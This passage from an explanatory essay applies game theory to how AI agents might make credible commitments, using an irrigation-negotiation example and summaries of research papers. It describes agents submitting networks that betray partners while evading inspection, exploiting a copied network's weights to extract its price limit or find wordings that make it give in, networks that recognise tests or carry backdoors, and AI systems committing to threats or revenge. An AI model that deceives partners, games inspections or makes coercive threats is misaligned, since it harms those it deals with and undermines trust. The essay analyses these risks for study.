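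Mutual distrust also remains an equilibrium. If the western agent expects the eastern agent to cheat more than 97.5% of the time, inspection isn't worth even 0.05 points to it. It refuses, and the eastern agent then has no reason to be honest.

The western agent would gain by binding itself to inspect. Suppose a public lottery forces it to inspect 51% of the time. Cheating would then give the eastern agent an average of 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96, slightly less than honesty would, so it stays honest. The western district averages about 2.97, compared with 2.85 without the commitment, even though it inspects slightly more often.

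### When simulation helps and when it hurts

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to learn exactly what the other will do. In the main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. Honest management earns each side $25,000, but the AI could instead steal everything. If simulating the AI costs $7,000, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates the AI five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If she couldn't simulate the AI, she would leave her money in the bank.

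They proved a similar result for games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, meaning that both players would do better if that player could bind itself in advance. If the simulating player gives up little enough payoff to run the simulation, this creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game. Some games with tied payoffs are exceptions.

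In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. But simulation can also harm the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. The next table, from the same paper, gives the inspector's payoff first.

| | Inspected agent plays left | Inspected agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Inspector plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

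The inspected agent does better playing left whatever the inspector does, so without inspection it plays left, and the inspector plays down and gets 2. If the inspector can look, the inspected agent can in effect move first by building itself to play right. The inspector sees this and can do no better than play up, which gives the inspector 1 and the inspected agent 2.

Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two partners can start a business that brings each 100 points. One partner then protects her savings with a random four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so he leaves her money alone. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and never starts the business, so neither gets the 100 points.

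### When inspection shows only the odds

These results assume that the simulator learns the exact action. Inspecting weights may reveal only the probability of each action, since a language model's output usually depends partly on chance. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) showed that simulation then no longer improves outcomes for both players in the basic trust game.

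At the standard payoffs, the eastern agent could submit a network that takes half with probability 0.34 and everything otherwise. Inspecting the network loses the western agent 0.05 points. Dealing then earns it an average of 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 points, slightly more than refusing, so it deals. Subtracting the loss from inspection leaves 0.97 points, less than it would have got by refusing without inspecting. A western agent that foresees this won't inspect, and there is no deal. In the calculation for clean tests, the western agent did at least as well by dealing as by refusing if the network betrayed it up to two thirds of the time. A strategic eastern agent will submit a network that betrays it nearly that often.

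Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that when the inspected agent chooses after observing the inspector's move, seeing the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both sides. Seeing the odds can help if the inspector has a good intermediate option. In their example, full trust earns Alice 20 if her partner Bob's robot is honest and loses her 100 if it cheats. Partial trust earns her 10 or loses her 25. She prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 88% of the time. Bob earns more under full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot honest at least that often. Similarly, the irrigation agents could agree on a smaller release of water as a fallback.

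They could also have the network always choose its most likely word, but it could still randomize by using tonight's gauge reading, which the western agent can't predict, in place of a coin toss. A firmer solution is for the western agent to commit in advance to refusing any network that cheats more than, say, 1% of the time. The model rules out this commitment by assuming that the inspector, here the western agent, always chooses its best response to what it finds. In practice, the eastern agent would need evidence that the western agent is bound by the rule, so the western agent would have to be open to inspection too.

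### The cost of being read

Someone with a copy of the eastern network can learn how much it will concede in a negotiation. Suppose the network will pay up to some amount below $100,000 for extra water. The western agent offers the copy the water for $50,000, then for $75,000 if it accepts or $25,000 if it refuses, and keeps halving the remaining range. If the copy answers consistently, 17 offers locate its limit to within a dollar, and the western agent can then ask the real network for a price just below that limit.

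The western agent can also search for wordings that make the network give in, or for facts about the district's finances that the network learned in training. It now has a valuable network that it can run, retrain or sell.

At the standard payoffs, an honest agent gains R − P = 2 points from the deal, so it should agree to have its weights read only if it loses less than 2 points by doing so. A network that took years to develop may be worth far more than one season's water, and nobody can take the weights back once another agent has copied them.

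The western agent could promise to erase its copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives erasing private information as an example of a commitment that could make AI systems more trustworthy, since people can't reliably forget at will. But the eastern agent would have to verify that the western agent had kept its promise.

### Disclosure on conditions

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied what agents could achieve if each could reveal its secrets only to others that had made suitable commitments.

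Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, but country 1 doesn't. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer. Country 2 then goes to war if its army is strong, although a peaceful split would have spared both countries the damage.

A strong country 2 keeps inspectors out, and the war happens, because inspecting its army would also reveal which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack either place on a guess, since it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one, but it would attack if it knew which was weak. In many similar games, by contrast, everyone with good news reveals it and silence counts as bad news, so in the end nobody can hide anything.

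In the model, each player has private information, its type, and submits a commitment device that can respond to the others' devices, as in a program equilibrium. The device determines which players its owner reveals its type to, and what its owner then does. A player can withhold its type but can't lie about it.

Each device in the proof reveals its player's type to the others and carries out that player's part of a joint plan if all the others use the agreed devices. If someone uses a different device, the others reveal nothing to that player and punish it. In the territorial dispute, the plan could combine a peaceful split with a promise not to attack the weak point. Country 2 would reveal its strength only if country 1 were already bound by that plan.

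DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any payoffs that meet two conditions: some joint plan can produce them, and each player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it without revealing their own types. The result covers efficient outcomes, where nobody could make one player better off without harming another, even knowing every player's type. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no player could gain by lying about its type, but that condition isn't needed here because disclosures are verifiable.

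They also built a version from programs that simulate each other and sometimes cooperate unconditionally, like Oesterheld's. Switching to another program can gain a player at most

u(1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game and ε is the probability that sets how often a program cooperates unconditionally. For u = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.1 points.

A neural network may hold the rule and the secrets in the same weights. The western agent then can't read the rule "reveal this only to agents that won't exploit it" without also reading what the rule protects. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest designing agents in separate parts, so that an agent could show its strategy without revealing its private information. They also describe a secure box, like the negotiation box, in which copies of the agents read each other completely but report only what each agent's device allows.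 If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

Partial disclosure would make this easier. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it might not need a promise from country 1 first. Partial disclosure isn't always enough, and it isn't possible when weights are handed over as a single file.

### Proving one property

A zero-knowledge proof might allow partial disclosure. The eastern agent would publish a hash of its weights and prove that the network with that hash has a certain property, without showing the weights.

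The easiest property to prove is that the network passed some tests. The eastern agent publishes the hash before the western agent chooses the tests, so the eastern agent can't tailor a network to them. At the speed reported for FlashProve, 1,500 tests with texts of about a thousand tokens and one-word answers would take about four hours, which seems reasonable when a season's water is at stake. However, the network may still recognise the tests or contain a backdoor, and the western agent has given up the ability to check the weights for either.

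A proof that the network would keep its promise on every possible input would be much better, but nobody can yet verify that for a large language model, even with full access to the weights. Doing the verification inside a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the work. Interpretability is also poorly suited to zero-knowledge proofs, because an investigator usually decides what to examine next after seeing the last result, so the eastern agent would have to prove each answer separately.

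The answers also reveal private information. If the western agent may ask whether the network would accept a given price, 17 zero-knowledge proofs reveal the network's price limit as well as a copy of the network would. The eastern agent therefore has to refuse some questions, and the western agent has to decide whether it is refusing to protect a trade secret or to hide a plan to cheat.

### Can the target of a threat refuse to look?

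Joint construction suits promises better than threats because it needs the other side's help. Leskelä argued that costly verification also suits promises better, since the target of a threat can decline to inspect.

The game of left and right supports this argument, because its inspector lost a point by being able to look. Someone who reads a threatener's weights is in a similar position. But refusing to look protects a target only if it would doubt the threat without looking. Suppose the eastern agent demands x points and threatens to do L points of damage if refused. If the western agent thinks the threat is real with probability r, and expects no further demands, it does better to give in whenever x is less than rL. With L = 100 and r = 0.1, it does better to give in to any demand below 10 points, even without an inspection.

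The western agent may already have learned that the eastern network carries out its threats while running it through thousands of situations to check the promise about the water. A proof limited to the promise would avoid this problem.

Leskelä made an exception for simple automatic mechanisms. If the eastern agent wires explosives to the dam and connects them to a timer that only a payment can stop, the western agent can understand the threat without reading any weights, and may be unable to avoid noticing it. Such mechanisms suit threats better than most trade agreements, because a timer can't judge what compensation would be fair. Smart contracts can also automate threats, as in the coin and nuclear war example.

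Some extortion includes a promise that the victim wants to verify. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring them. A victim who values the files at $100,000 and sees a 50% chance that the hacker will restore them will pay up to $50,000. If the victim could verify the promise, they would pay up to $100,000, so they would gladly help with the inspection. Leskelä's argument therefore works best for threats that come without such a promise and are too complicated for a simple device.

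### Racing to commit first

A threat has less effect on an agent that has already committed to not giving in, so both sides may rush to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this race as a danger for agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, regardless of who started the quarrel.

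The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. The reservoir example becomes a game of Chicken if the dam breaks when both districts pump as fast as they can. Each district then gets 0 if both defect, and a district that takes half while the other takes everything gets 1. The other payoffs stay at 5 and 3.

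If the eastern agent visibly binds itself to take everything, the western agent does best to take half and accept 1 point. If neither can see whether the other has bound itself, and the western agent does so with probability r, the eastern agent averages 5(1 − r) points by binding itself and 3(1 − r) + r by taking half. Binding itself is better when r is below 2/3. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each agent binds itself two thirds of the time, so the dam breaks in four cases out of nine. Each district averages 1.67 points, compared with 3 if both took half.

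When each agent commits matters less here than which one learns of the other's commitment before making its own. An agent that reads another's weights before committing may become the second mover. It therefore has a reason to commit before looking, when it knows least about the other agent.

Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different theories of fair bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the western system can gain up to 5 points while the eastern one still gains 10, and each further point for the west, up to 10 in total, costs the east 2. The Nash solution gives the west 5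 and the east 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both 6.67. If the east follows Nash and the west follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, each sees as bullying what the other considers a fair demand. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the two systems meet years after making their commitments, which then lead them to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not foresee such a disaster, because they may come under pressure to commit early, before they have thought the matter through. Humans seldom make devastating threats, but an AI system could commit to lifelong revenge by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against.

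A critic of the post replied that sensible agents needn't give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents can divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. The other, which considers $5 fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then averages slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. This policy also limits the losses when agents honestly disagree about what is fair, since a demand for $6 still leads to a deal about five times in six.

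However, the reply deters only agents that respond to incentives. An agent that has already committed to demanding $6 will still demand it, and both sides will sometimes end up with nothing. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn the reply into a general decision theory. Others suggested that agents should wait to think about what their adversaries might commit to until they have found a good way to bargain. This would help only if the agents could resist the pressure to commit in the meantime.

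### No way back from a mistake

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* weighs the danger of extortion against the harm of being unable to commit. It mentions the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped cause the First World War, and that a credible Russian promise not to expand might have prevented it. But the ability to make credible commitments also encourages brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of disaster to make the other back down.

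A binding promise can also turn out to be a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. Once the system was triggered, there was little chance to stop the launch. Even a 0.1% chance of a false launch each year adds up to about 5% over 50 years.

Human oversight reduces this risk but may not remove it. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. A commitment may also be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives its maker a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent.

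The report recommends restricting which commitments AI systems may make and in which areas. It cites existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. It also calls for research on agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. For example, the irrigation agents could let either side ask for new terms after a dam failure, but the eastern agent might then exaggerate a crack in the dam to escape its promise.

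It also proposes giving agents lasting identities so that they can build reputations instead of relying on commitment devices. An agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats too, but only by bearing the losses from carrying them out and escaping punishment afterwards. That makes reputation harder to misuse than commitment devices, though it does little to make a promise credible between strangers who will deal only once.
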